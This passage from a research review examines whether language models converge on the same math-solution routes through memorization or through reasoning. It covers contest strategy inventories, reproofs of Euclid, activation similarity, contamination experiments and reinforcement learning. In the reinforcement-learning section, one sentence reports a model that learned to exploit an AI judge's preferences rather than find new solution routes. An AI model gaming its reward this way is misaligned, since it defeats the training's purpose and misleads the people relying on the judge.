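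Models that miss a third or more of the published strategies could still be working from memory. A model might remember only the first solution on a page, or the one that other sites copied, and fail to list the rest. Yang and colleagues don't rule out recall, and the strategy counts don't distinguish what the models remembered from what they worked out. One could check whether the models mostly found the strategies that appear first on the page or on several sites. But the result would be ambiguous, because editors may put the most natural solution first, and a model that reasons would also find that one most easily.

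The bigger limitation for measuring convergence is that the strategy counts don't show which route a model prefers. Yang and colleagues took those counts from the prompt that asked for several solutions, and used the single-solution prompt only to measure accuracy. A model could list both the bijection and casework for the tower problem and still use the bijection every time someone asks for one solution. The overlap between two models' lists therefore doesn't show how often they would choose the same route. The single-solution prompt also asked for a summary of the method and its key steps, so coding those 320 solutions by strategy would give a first estimate of route agreement between the models.

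Strategies that a model lists in one reply also aren't separate attempts, because the model writes the later ones after it has already reached an answer. In one strategy for finding the area where two triangles inside a regular hexagon overlap, Claude Opus 4.6 subtracted the corners and got the right answer, $\frac{15\sqrt{3}}{32}$. It then made a mistake while checking the result and settled on $\frac{3\sqrt{3}}{8}$, a number that nothing in that strategy had produced. Presumably it came from an earlier strategy in the same reply. Claude answered 76 of the 80 problems correctly when asked for one solution, but gave at least one correct strategy on only 69 when asked for several.

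### Strategies missing from the published set

The four models also produced 50 valid strategies that were not among the 217. Yang and colleagues describe some of these as "independently discovered by multiple systems". The models can't have copied these shared strategies from the archive, so they might seem to be the best evidence that models converge by reasoning.

The table's totals give a rough idea of how often models shared an unlisted strategy. The last column adds up to 89 finds, so on average 1.8 of the four models found each of the 50 unlisted strategies. Of those finds, 39 were repeats, and each strategy can have at most three repeats, so more than one model must have found at least 13 of the 50. The models shared published strategies more often. At least one model found 175 of these, and on average 2.9 models found each one, for a total of 508 finds.

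We would expect that difference if models share strategies because they learned them from the same pages, but it could also arise without recall. People post the methods that occur to them, and a method that occurs to many people may well occur to many models. The unlisted strategies are, almost by definition, those that human solvers found less obvious or less worth writing up.

Some of the models' strategies may be missing from the archive only because few people posted solutions, so a strategy that is new relative to the archive can still be quite ordinary. Yang and colleagues deliberately included problems with a single recorded solution. Their inventory has 13 problems with one published strategy, and the models added 15 strategies to those, or more than one per problem. On the other 67 problems, the models added about one strategy for every two problems.

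A route can also be well known from somewhere else. In a problem from the 2016 AMC 12A, Jerry starts at 0 on the number line and tosses a fair coin eight times, moving up one for heads and down one for tails. The task is to find the probability that he reaches 4 at some point. The four published strategies count the successful sequences by the number of heads, by when Jerry first reaches 4, with Pascal's triangle, or by grouping the tosses in pairs.

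Gemini used the reflection principle instead. If a sequence reaches 4 but ends below it, swapping heads and tails after the first time it reaches 4 produces a sequence that ends equally far above 4. The sequences that reach 4 and end below it therefore match one to one with those that end above it. Nine sequences end above 4 (one has eight heads, and the other eight have seven heads), so nine reach 4 and end below it. Another 28 end exactly at 4, which gives $9 + 9 + 28 = 46$ successful sequences out of 256, a probability of $\frac{23}{128}$.

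No solution in the published set for this problem uses the reflection principle, but it is a standard tool for this kind of random walk, and many probability textbooks teach it. If a second model had also used it, the most likely shared source would have been those textbooks. DeepSeek's solution to the same problem is also missing from the published set. It uses dynamic programming, an equally standard technique, to fill in a table of how many sequences succeed from each position.

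A model's solution occasionally names its source. For a problem about counting strings of digits, one model's solution described five drivers choosing among six parking spots on a circle and used the circle's symmetry to get $6^5/6 = 1296$. It called this "Pollak's Cyclic Shift", after an argument about parking cars that mathematicians credit to Henry Pollak. Yang and colleagues matched the solution to a published strategy. If the archive had not included that strategy, the solution would have counted as new, even though the model had evidently learned the argument and its name.

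If several models share a strategy that is missing from a problem's page on Art of Problem Solving, that is evidence that they did not copy it from there. They may still have taken it from another page, applied a technique they had all learned, or worked it out themselves. Searching other published solutions to the same problem for each shared strategy would at least narrow down the possibilities.

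### Reproving Euclid

Contest solutions have been online for a couple of decades, but Euclid's *Elements* has circulated for more than two thousand years, so its proofs are about as canonical as proofs can be. It builds up geometry and number theory from a few axioms in 465 propositions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove every proposition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each proved it once.

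For each proposition, a model received the statement, every earlier proposition, and Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions (general axioms, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other). It received no human proof. It had to write a proof and list everything the proof cited. The researchers compared each list with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation by dividing the number of items the two lists shared by the number of distinct items across both.

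The average overlap was about 0.68 between Opus runs and about 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. The first figure shows that Opus is consistent with itself, not that different models agree. Li and colleagues also compared the models and report that the models' citations were generally closer to each other's than to Heath's. They conclude that AI has its own proving style, which they call "building from the ground up". About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's, and the shares for Fable and Astra were similar to Opus's or higher.

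The gap between 0.68 and 0.37 probably overstates the difference in routes. Heath's proofs cite about 4.1 items on average and Opus's about 7.7. Even if an average Opus proof cited every item in an average Heath proof, the overlap would be only $4.1/7.7 \approx 0.53$. Suppose Heath cites four propositions, and two Opus proofs both cite those four plus the same four axioms. The Opus proofs overlap completely with each other but only by half with Heath's, although all three may take the same route.

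The study also includes only one human version, Heath's text, as Li and colleagues point out, so we don't know how much two mathematicians' proofs would overlap if each proved all 465 propositions. If that overlap were also around 0.37, Opus would be unusual in being consistent but not in differing from Heath.

The researchers compared the proofs' citations and also had an AI judge compare the proofs themselves. If the two citation lists were identical, the judge recorded a perfect match. Otherwise, it checked whether both proofs depended on the same key intermediate conclusions. If they did, it classed the AI proof as following the same path at a different level of detail, and if not, as taking a different path. The Opus figures in the table are totals for three runs, after the model replaced 26 flawed proofs.

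| Model | Same citations as Heath | Same path, different detail | Different path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 64 (5%) | 952 (68%) | 379 (27%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 28 (6%) | 403 (87%) | 34 (7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 (2%) | 295 (63%) | 161 (35%) |

By this classification, Opus followed Heath's route in about 73% of its proofs, Fable in 93% and Astra in 65%. So models can cite quite differently from Heath and still mostly take his route. Spelling out an axiom that Heath leaves unstated is more a choice of exposition than of route. A proof can therefore follow the human route in the AI style, which is why the study supports both a shared style and recall of Euclid.

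The counts also bound how often two models from different companies took the same route. Fable departed from Heath's route on 34 propositions and Astra on 161, so the two models took different routes on at least 127, more than a quarter of Euclid's propositions. Both followed Heath on at least 270. Their agreement is still substantial, at between 58% and 73% of the propositions, depending on how their departures overlap.

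These figures depend heavily on the judge. Two team members with mathematical training reviewed every proof the judge had marked as flawed and 18 of the Opus proofs it had marked as taking a different path. They confirmed all 18 but found four borderline. They did not review a sample from the "same path, different detail" group, which is the largest and matters most for recall.

Even if the classification is right, a model might follow Heath for reasons other than recall. Euclid arranged his propositions so that each one prepares for later ones, and the models received them in his order. A solver who had never read the *Elements* but knew which results were available might often rebuild Euclid's argument, because the earlier propositions supply what it needs. Short proofs leave especially little room for alternatives. The share of Opus proofs that took a different path rose from 10% for the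 propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. Recall would produce much the same pattern, since short proofs are presumably easier to remember.

Propositions 9.9 and 9.10 give a small but more direct test, because their statements in the dataset happen to cover only square numbers, while Heath's proofs also cover cubes. A model reproducing the published text would probably have included the cubes. The judge at first marked three Opus proofs as flawed for leaving them out, but human reviewers corrected it because the proofs established everything the statements required. On these two propositions at least, Opus was not simply repeating Heath, though it may have remembered the idea and adapted it to the statement.

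The proofs that differ from Heath's also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues give Proposition 5.18 as an example where the AI proof and Heath's share no citations. In modern notation, the proposition is that if $a:b = c:d$, then $(a+b):b = (c+d):d$. Heath's proof is indirect and cites three earlier propositions. The AI proof works directly from Euclid's definition of equal ratios. Under that definition, $a:b = c:d$ means that for all whole numbers $m$ and $n$, $ma$ is greater than, equal to or less than $nb$ exactly when $mc$ is respectively greater than, equal to or less than $nd$.

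A direct argument compares $m(a+b)$ with $nb$. If $m \ge n$, then $m(a+b)$ is larger than $nb$, and $m(c+d)$ is likewise larger than $nd$. If $m < n$, subtracting $mb$ from both sides leaves $ma$ to compare with $(n-m)b$. Since $a:b = c:d$, $mc$ compares the same way with $(n-m)d$, and adding $md$ to both sides gives the result for $m(c+d)$ and $nd$.

This route differs from Heath's, but a model may not have invented it. Commentators and textbook writers have been reworking Euclid's proofs for centuries, and unpacking a definition is among the first things students of proof learn. A route that differs from one published text could therefore come from another text or from a learned habit. In the Opus proofs that took a different route, on average 47% of the citations that Heath did not use were to results that his own references ultimately depend on. The models were often using the same material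 as Heath but starting from earlier results.

The differences between the models are also hard to explain by recall alone. All three must have had ample opportunity to learn the *Elements*, yet Astra left Heath's route nearly five times as often as Fable. Fable may remember Euclid better, or it may be better at recognizing which earlier propositions are useful. The study can't separate these possibilities, because either ability would produce similar proofs.

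### Similarity inside the models

Looking at what happens inside the models might settle what written solutions leave open. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the internal activations (the numbers a model computes at each layer) of 16 open-weight models on 800 questions, drawn in equal parts from GSM8K and from tests of science, common sense and common misconceptions.

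They used a measure called Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of two models' activations, with one row per question and each column centred on its average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the two models arrange the questions in a similar pattern, so that questions with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

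Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this "decision" layer and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models represent a question similarly but reason about it differently.

The first half of that interpretation needs a caveat, because much of the similarity in activations evidently comes from how such models are built rather than from what they learn. In a separate comparison, pairs of untrained models with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained pairs averaged 0.612.

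The second half is a larger step. The activations come from the last token of the question, before a model has written any of its solution, so they don't show which route it would take. The later layers also prepare each model's output, and the models have different vocabularies, which could make those layers differ even if the reasoning were the same. Two models could have low CKA in their later layers and still both write out the bijection.

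In three of the study's four tests, the models' activations were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong, although the difference was negligible on the common-sense test. On GSM8K, they were more alike on the questions that most of them got right, with a CKA of 0.89 compared with 0.76 on the hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic problems allow few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they say they arrived at this explanation after the fact and that it needs testing. It fits with Lee and colleagues' finding that fewer than 1% of GSM8K problems had three workable approaches. But the activations might also be alike because the models had all learned the same worked solutions to easy arithmetic problems.

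## Training experiments that control what a model has memorized

A researcher who controls the training data can train one model with the published solution to a problem and an otherwise identical model without it, then have both solve the problem many times and compare their routes. Researchers can't run this experiment on finished models. If memorization makes models converge on one route, the model that saw the solution should take the published route more often. The closest experiments measured wording, answers or accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about routes.

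### Turning up the pressure to memorize

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied how strongly training pushes a model to memorize. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}$, that is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Zhang and Emami added a second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}$, which they calculate in the same way after dividing all the scores by 0.1. This makes the gaps between scores ten times larger, so the model pays heavily whenever a wrong token outscores the right one. The combined loss is

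$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}.$$

The experiment used otherwise identical models trained at six values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Ordinary training already causes some memorization, so $\alpha$ controls only the additional pressure to memorize.

To check that $\alpha$ controlled memorization, the researchers inserted 50 questions with answers from each of five tests into the training data and held out another 950 per test. As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy on the inserted questions rose for all six models on all five tests, while accuracy on the held-out questions barely changed. In one run with GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 63.5% to 73.2% on inserted science questions and from 63.2% to 64.8% on held-out ones.

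Some of the checks are less convincing. At $\alpha = 1$ only the second loss remains. When Zhang and Emami trained GPT-2 Small on that loss in a separate comparison, it got just 67.4% of the inserted science questions right, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy that keeps rising up to $\alpha = 1$. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability, so memorizing the inserted text should widen the perplexity gap between held-out and inserted text. Zhang and Emami instead took a shrinking gap as a sign of stronger memorization.

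To measure how similar the model's outputs were, they sampled ten continuations of each of eight opening phrases from GPT-2 Small. For every pair of continuations, they divided the number of tokens the two shared by the number of distinct tokens across both. This ratio, called self-similarity, averaged 0.372 at $\alpha = 0$ and rose with each increase in $\alpha$, reaching 0.528 at $\alpha = 1$. The increase is the most direct evidence available that pressure to memorize makes a model's outputs more alike.

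However, none of the eight phrases poses a problem with several valid routes. For "The capital of France is", the sampled continuations were varied and wrong at $\alpha = 0$, while at 0.4 two of the three that Zhang and Emami print answered Paris. Some of the extra similarity may therefore come from the model settling on the only right answer, which would happen however it had learned the answer. That explanation would not apply to funnelling on the tower problem, where casework and the bijection are both correct. Self-similarity also compares a model's outputs only with each other, not with those of other models.

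### Exposure without sameness

If memorizing a solution makes outputs alike, it is tempting to infer that a model with varied outputs never saw the solution. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested a contamination detector built on that inference. The detector, called CDD, takes the model's most probable solution to a problem, $s_0$, and 50 random samples $s_1, \dots, s_{50}$. It then calculates the share of samples that nearly match $s_0$:

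$$\text{Peak} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le 0.05\,\ell\right].$$

Here ED is the number of token edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn one solution into the other, and $\ell$ is the length of the longest solution. CDD cuts solutions off at 100 tokens, so a near match differs by at most five edits. CDD counts a problem with a high peak as contaminated.

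Sela trained three small Pythia models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, on data containing 1, 5 or 10 copies of selected test problems and their solutions. Some models received full training, and others were trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters and trains only those. Sela compared CDD with two tests based on likelihood. One measures the perplexity of the problem text, and the other, Min-k% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the text's least probable 20% of tokens. The table shows how often each test correctly separated contaminated GSM8K problems from clean ones for the largest model. Guessing would score 50%.

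| Training | Copies | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light LoRA (0.19% as many parameters) | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| Heavier LoRA (5.9%) | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Full | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| | 5 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

After three passes of full training on a single copy, perplexity identified every contaminated problem. CDD did no better than guessing, even though Sela set its threshold to the value that worked best on the evaluation problems. Across GSM8K, MATH and a programming test, CDD scored above 55% in 7 of 27 conditions, and perplexity in 26.

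One of the contaminated problems asks how many crayons a girl has if she loses half of her 18 and buys 20 more. After light training on ten copies, the model answered 42 in its most probable solution and 38 in a random sample, so varied output doesn't rule out exposure. After full training, both outputs gave the published solution and the right answer, 29.

The lightly trained model in Sela's experiment varied in its mistakes, not in its routes. CDD would also count a model as varied if it always took one route but reworded it. Model size matters too. The researchers who introduced CDD had reported good results on models with 7 billion parameters. Sela thinks the deciding factor is the absolute number of trained parameters, and warns against extending the findings to larger models.

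In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between exposure and recall in models trained from scratch. They mixed 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems, with solutions, into ordinary web text and trained a separate model on each mixture at each of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. Models trained on up to about ten copies solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum.

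The probabilities that the models gave to the published solutions changed much sooner. For almost every model, a single copy lowered the loss on those solutions below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated an uncontaminated model would reach with unlimited computing power. That comparison is shaky because the estimate extrapolates a curve fitted to very small models. But the early drop in loss fits Sela's finding that exposure changes the likelihood a model gives to a solution well before it changes the solutions the model writes.

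The heavily dosed models had evidently learned a text rather than a route, because their accuracy fell to almost zero when the same problems, with the same numbers, were worded differently. Their recall also depended on the sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Accuracy was stable up to a temperature of about 0.56, but between 0 and 1 it fell by a factor of up to 40 at high doses, compared with about 2 at low doses. It fell most on long solutions. For the largest model, at 316 copies, the same rise in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

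The reason is that a model reciting a solution has to stay on track at every token. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the average loss at token $t$ roughly followed $E + A t^{-b}$, so the model grew more certain as it went along. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing a whole solution of $T$ tokens:

$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-b}\left(T^{1-b}-1\right)\right).$$

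If $E$ is 0.01, the first term alone reduces the chance of reciting the whole solution to about 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. If $E$ is close to zero and $b$ is greater than 1, the second term levels off, and a model that gets through the opening will probably recite even a very long solution. Raising the temperature is roughly like lowering $b$, and can make a model fail to recite a solution it would otherwise recite reliably.

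Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that high temperatures expose memorization for this reason. The test is weaker for routes, because a route takes far fewer tokens to remember than a solution. "Put the spare cube on top" is enough to determine the bijection, and a capable model could fill in the rest in its own words. Raising the temperature might then prevent word-for-word recall without changing the recalled route. Experiments on models of up to 344 million parameters can't show whether this happens, because those models solved almost no problems that they had not memorized.

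### Completing a half-given problem

Outside researchers can't retrain a finished model with and without a given page, but they can test whether it has memorized a problem's text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut off problems after 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had several models continue them. If a model reproduces the missing text exactly, that suggests the problem was in its training data. For comparison, they included two problem sets from 2025, released after Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

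| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The comparison sets matter because some endings are easy to guess. When the models received 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17% of them and Llama 10%, probably because contest problems tend to end in stock phrases. From 60%, neither completed any, so guessing can't explain Qwen's 54.6% on MATH-500. Minerva Math has been public since 2022, yet Qwen completed hardly any of it, so publication doesn't guarantee memorization. A failure to complete a problem also doesn't show that a model never saw it, since Sela's models had learned from problems they couldn't recite.

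Success is much weaker evidence about the route. In one example, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model correctly completed the question, which is about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, then reasoned its way to the right answer, 7. The number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power exactly when $n$ divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. The model might have recited this argument as it had the question, or worked it out as it would for any other question.

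Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This doesn't establish that Qwen had memorized the answers, because it could restore the missing text in 54.6% of cases and may then have solved the complete problem. Wu and colleagues note that Qwen's answers to incomplete problems came with coherent reasoning and even program code, and infer that its training data may have paired the problems with detailed solutions, as contest archives do.

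A researcher could test whether a model has memorized a published solution by giving it the problem and the first half of that solution. An exact continuation would show that the model had memorized the solution. It wouldn't show that the model would have chosen the same route if given only the problem, because the half it was given already follows that route.

To get problems that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They call the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. Because there is essentially one way to evaluate an arithmetic expression, the dataset can test whether memory raises accuracy but not whether memory narrows the choice of route.

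### Memorizing and reasoning together

Proof that a model has memorized a problem would not show that it solves the problem from memory. The classic experiments on this use Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights. If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight making a false statement, which is impossible, so Ann is the knight and Bob the knave. If Bob instead says "we are of different kinds", then Ann is the knave and Bob the knight, because if Ann were a knight, Bob would be a knave telling the truth. The same method solves both puzzles, but a model that had merely memorized the first answer would get the second wrong.

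Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned this into a memorization score:

$$\text{LiMem} = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved both before and after the change}}{\text{total}}.$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after a small change, its score is 0.36. The score is high when the model solves many puzzles but often fails when they are slightly changed.

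Researchers trained Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each group size from two to eight people. On eight-person puzzles from the training set, memorization scores reached about 0.5, meaning that for roughly half of the puzzles, the models solved the original but failed on a slightly changed version. Changing a puzzle's logic caused more errors than changing its wording.

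The models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer had at least one person's role wrong, which memorizing the answers is unlikely to explain. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

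As Llama3-8B trained, its memorization score rose, while the share of its solved puzzles that it could no longer solve after they were changed fell. Both can happen if accuracy rises fast enough, because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, suppose a model at first solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change, and later solves 90% and fails half of those. Its score rises from 0.32 to 0.45, while the share of all puzzles that it solves both before and after the change rises from 8% to 45%.

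The score can also reflect a habit rather than memorization. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, the trained models solved almost nothing, and Llama's score reached about 0.8. The researchers suspect the models associate the word "knight" with honesty. If so, the models' failure is weak evidence that they had memorized the particular puzzles.

These experiments measured the models' answers, not the routes they took to reach them. Schaeffer and colleagues' models gained almost nothing beyond the memorized text. The difference between these results suggests that the balance between memorizing and reasoning depends on what the model can already do and how varied its training examples are.

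### One solution per training problem

Outputs can also narrow because of how a model was trained, whether or not it met the test problem. Ju and colleagues, who partly blame the use of one solution per training problem, tested a remedy, which was to train on several varied solutions to each problem. To pick solutions that differ in more than wording, they used their measure Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD). A language model summarizes each solution in three to five steps, and an embedding model converts each step into a vector. If the shorter summary has steps $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the longer one has steps $b_1, \dots, b_n$, then

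$$\text{RPD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j}\left(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\right).$$

RPD matches each step in the shorter summary with the most similar step in the longer one, so a solution that only adds detail to another gets a low score. On 100 problems, a separate AI judge found that the pair with the highest RPD used different strategies 53% of the time, compared with 27% for random pairs. RPD is therefore better than chance, but it often gives a high score to two solutions that use the same strategy.

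Ju and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 examples each. One copy was trained on 300 random problems with one solution each, and another on 100 problems with three solutions each, all chosen for high RPD. The two did about equally well on a single attempt at a new problem. With sixteen attempts, the copy trained on varied solutions was more likely to get at least one right, by 2.8 percentage points on average over three benchmarks and by 5 points on AIME 2024.

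The effect on variety was less clear. Ju and colleagues sampled sixteen solutions to each of the hardest MATH-500 problems and measured the average RPD between correct ones, multiplied by 100. Training on varied solutions raised the average from 15.17 to 15.80 on problems that the model solved 2 to 12 times, but lowered it from 13.30 to 12.62 on problems that it solved at least 13 times. Ju and colleagues interpret this as sensible behaviour, since a model can explore on hard problems and stick to what works on easy ones. But researchers most often observe agreement on problems that models nearly always solve, and on those problems the training made solutions slightly more alike. The differences are small, and Ju and colleagues measured them with the same score they had used to pick the training data.

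The experiment also does not isolate the number of solutions as the cause, because the two copies learned from different problems. When Ju and colleagues tested the choice of problems and the choice of solutions separately, picking varied solutions to random problems raised the success rate over sixteen attempts only from 77.2% to 77.4%. Picking problems that had varied solutions, but using random solutions to them, raised it to 78.4%, and picking both for variety raised it to 79.3%. Much of the benefit seems to have come from training on problems that can be solved in several ways.

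### Reinforcement learning

A model can also narrow to fewer solution routes without being shown any solution. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. GRPO limits how far each update can move the probability of a token, and usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

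Suppose a model attempts the tower problem sixteen times. It uses the bijection ten times, always correctly, and casework six times, with an arithmetic slip in three. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group's average is $13/16 \approx 0.81$. Each bijection solution scores 0.19 above that average, while the casework solutions score 0.31 below it on average. GRPO will therefore tend to shift the model towards the bijection simply because the model makes fewer mistakes with it, even though casework is just as valid.

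Lee and colleagues used their AI judge to measure such narrowing directly in routes. The table shows approach coverage for sixteen correct solutions (cov@16) in two Qwen models before and after training. The last three rows show variants of reinforcement learning that also reward variety.

| Training | cov@16, Qwen2.5-3B | cov@16, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.761 |
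| DQO (rewards distance between embeddings) | 1.853 | 1.508 |
| DIVER (rewards different wording) | 1.519 | 1.524 |
| DIVER (rewards different equations) | 1.884 | 1.573 |

GRPO reduced coverage by 22% in the smaller model and 10% in the larger one. Over the same training, the share of problems solved on a single attempt rose from 15% to 28% and from 19% to 37%, respectively. The three variants did little to help, and on the larger model they all left fewer routes than plain GRPO, because a model can earn a reward for different wording or equations without changing its route. Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding variety as judged by an AI, but the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of finding new routes.

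This is the best evidence that routes can narrow even when a model hasn't read one published solution too often. If several developers use similar reinforcement learning, it could push their models towards the same reliable route. But coverage doesn't show whether the two models ended up with the same routes.

Reinforcement learning may also strengthen recall. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO while rewarding it at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. On RandomCalculation, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, while correct rewards did. They trace the difference to GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible. It can hit only the lower limit, so random rewards push its probability up on balance.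 A token at 0.5 can hit either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, and gets no such push. GRPO can therefore strengthen whatever a model already strongly favours, which on a memorized problem may be the published solution.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this account. Much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format that Wu and colleagues used in training, since the model already did far better without that format before the training. Contest problems also differ from random arithmetic in ways other than whether Qwen had seen them. A cleaner test would measure approach coverage before and after GRPO on two groups of multi-route problems of similar difficulty. The model would be able to complete the first group from partial text, and the second would have been published after its training. If coverage fell much further on the first group, reinforcement learning would probably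 be amplifying recall, whereas equal falls would suggest that the training method itself was the cause.

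## Altered versions of known problems

Anyone who can query a model can test it for recall by changing a problem it may have memorized. Some edits change the answer but leave the published route working. Others change a few words so that the published route fails.

### Two edits to the tower problem

In the original problem, a child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds towers of eight. For a simple variant, give the child a third red cube and ask for towers of nine. One of the ten cubes is still left over, so putting it on top still matches each nine-cube tower with exactly one ten-cube tower. The bijection gives

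$$\frac{10!}{3!\,3!\,4!} = 4200,$$

which is correct.

A hard variant uses the original cubes but towers of seven, which leaves two cubes over. A solver who puts both on top and counts the nine-cube towers gets 1260 again, which is too many. Two spare cubes of the same colour can go on top in only one way, but a red and a blue one can go on in either order, so one seven-cube tower becomes two nine-cube towers and is counted twice.

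Casework by the colours of the spare cubes still works, though it now needs six cases:

| Spare cubes | Seven-cube towers |
|---|---|
| Two red | 35 |
| Two blue | 105 |
| Two green | 210 |
| Red and blue | 105 |
| Red and green | 140 |
| Blue and green | 210 |
| Total | 805 |

The first three cases add up to 350 and the last three to 455. Counting the last three twice gives $350 + 2 \times 455 = 1260$, the same wrong answer the bijection gives.

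### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what we would expect from three groups of models: those that have memorized the answer to the original problem, those that have memorized the bijection, and those that have memorized neither and reason each time.

| What the models do | Original (1260) | Simple variant (4200) | Hard variant (805) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the answer | Right. Route agreement unpredictable | Wrong, with 1260. Route agreement unpredictable |
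| Recall the bijection | Right. High agreement | Right. High agreement | Wrong, with 1260. High agreement |
| Reason afresh | Mostly right. Agreement depends on how strongly the problem favours one route | Mostly right. Agreement about the same as on the original | Right less often, with varied mistakes. Agreement may be high on casework |

Route agreement is unpredictable in the first row because a model that already has the answer can write any derivation that seems to lead to it.

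All three groups are accurate on the original problem, so accuracy can't separate them. Agreement can't either if models that reason also tend to use the bijection. The simple variant identifies models that recall only the answer, but it doesn't separate models that recall the bijection from models that reason their way to it, which was the difficulty with Cases A and B.

The hard variant does separate those two groups, but it no longer separates models that recall the answer from models that recall the bijection, since both give 1260. A researcher could fix this by changing the number of cubes as well as the height. With 3 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and towers of eight, the right answer is 2660, a model that applies the bijection gets 4200, and a model that recalls the original answer says 1260.

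Even then, high agreement on the hard variant could mean either that every model wrongly used the bijection or that every model found casework, so the agreement rate is of little use without a record of which route each model took. A model might also recall the bijection, notice that it double-counts, and switch to casework, and its final solution would then look like fresh reasoning.

A correct answer also does not show that the route was new. Casework is canonical too, and a model that remembered the three-case solution could extend it to six cases. Another model could repair the bijection by subtracting the 455 towers it counted twice. A hard variant breaks one published route, so it tests only for recall of that route.

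### Changing the numbers

Researchers started with simple variants because programs can produce them in bulk. Someone replaces the names and numbers in a problem with blanks, and a program fills them in and works out the answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two projects from 2024 that did this for widely used test sets: GSM-Symbolic for the school word problems in GSM8K, and Functional MATH for the competition problems in MATH. Functional MATH reported that the models it tested, the best of which was GPT-4, lost 58% to 80% of their accuracy on the new versions.

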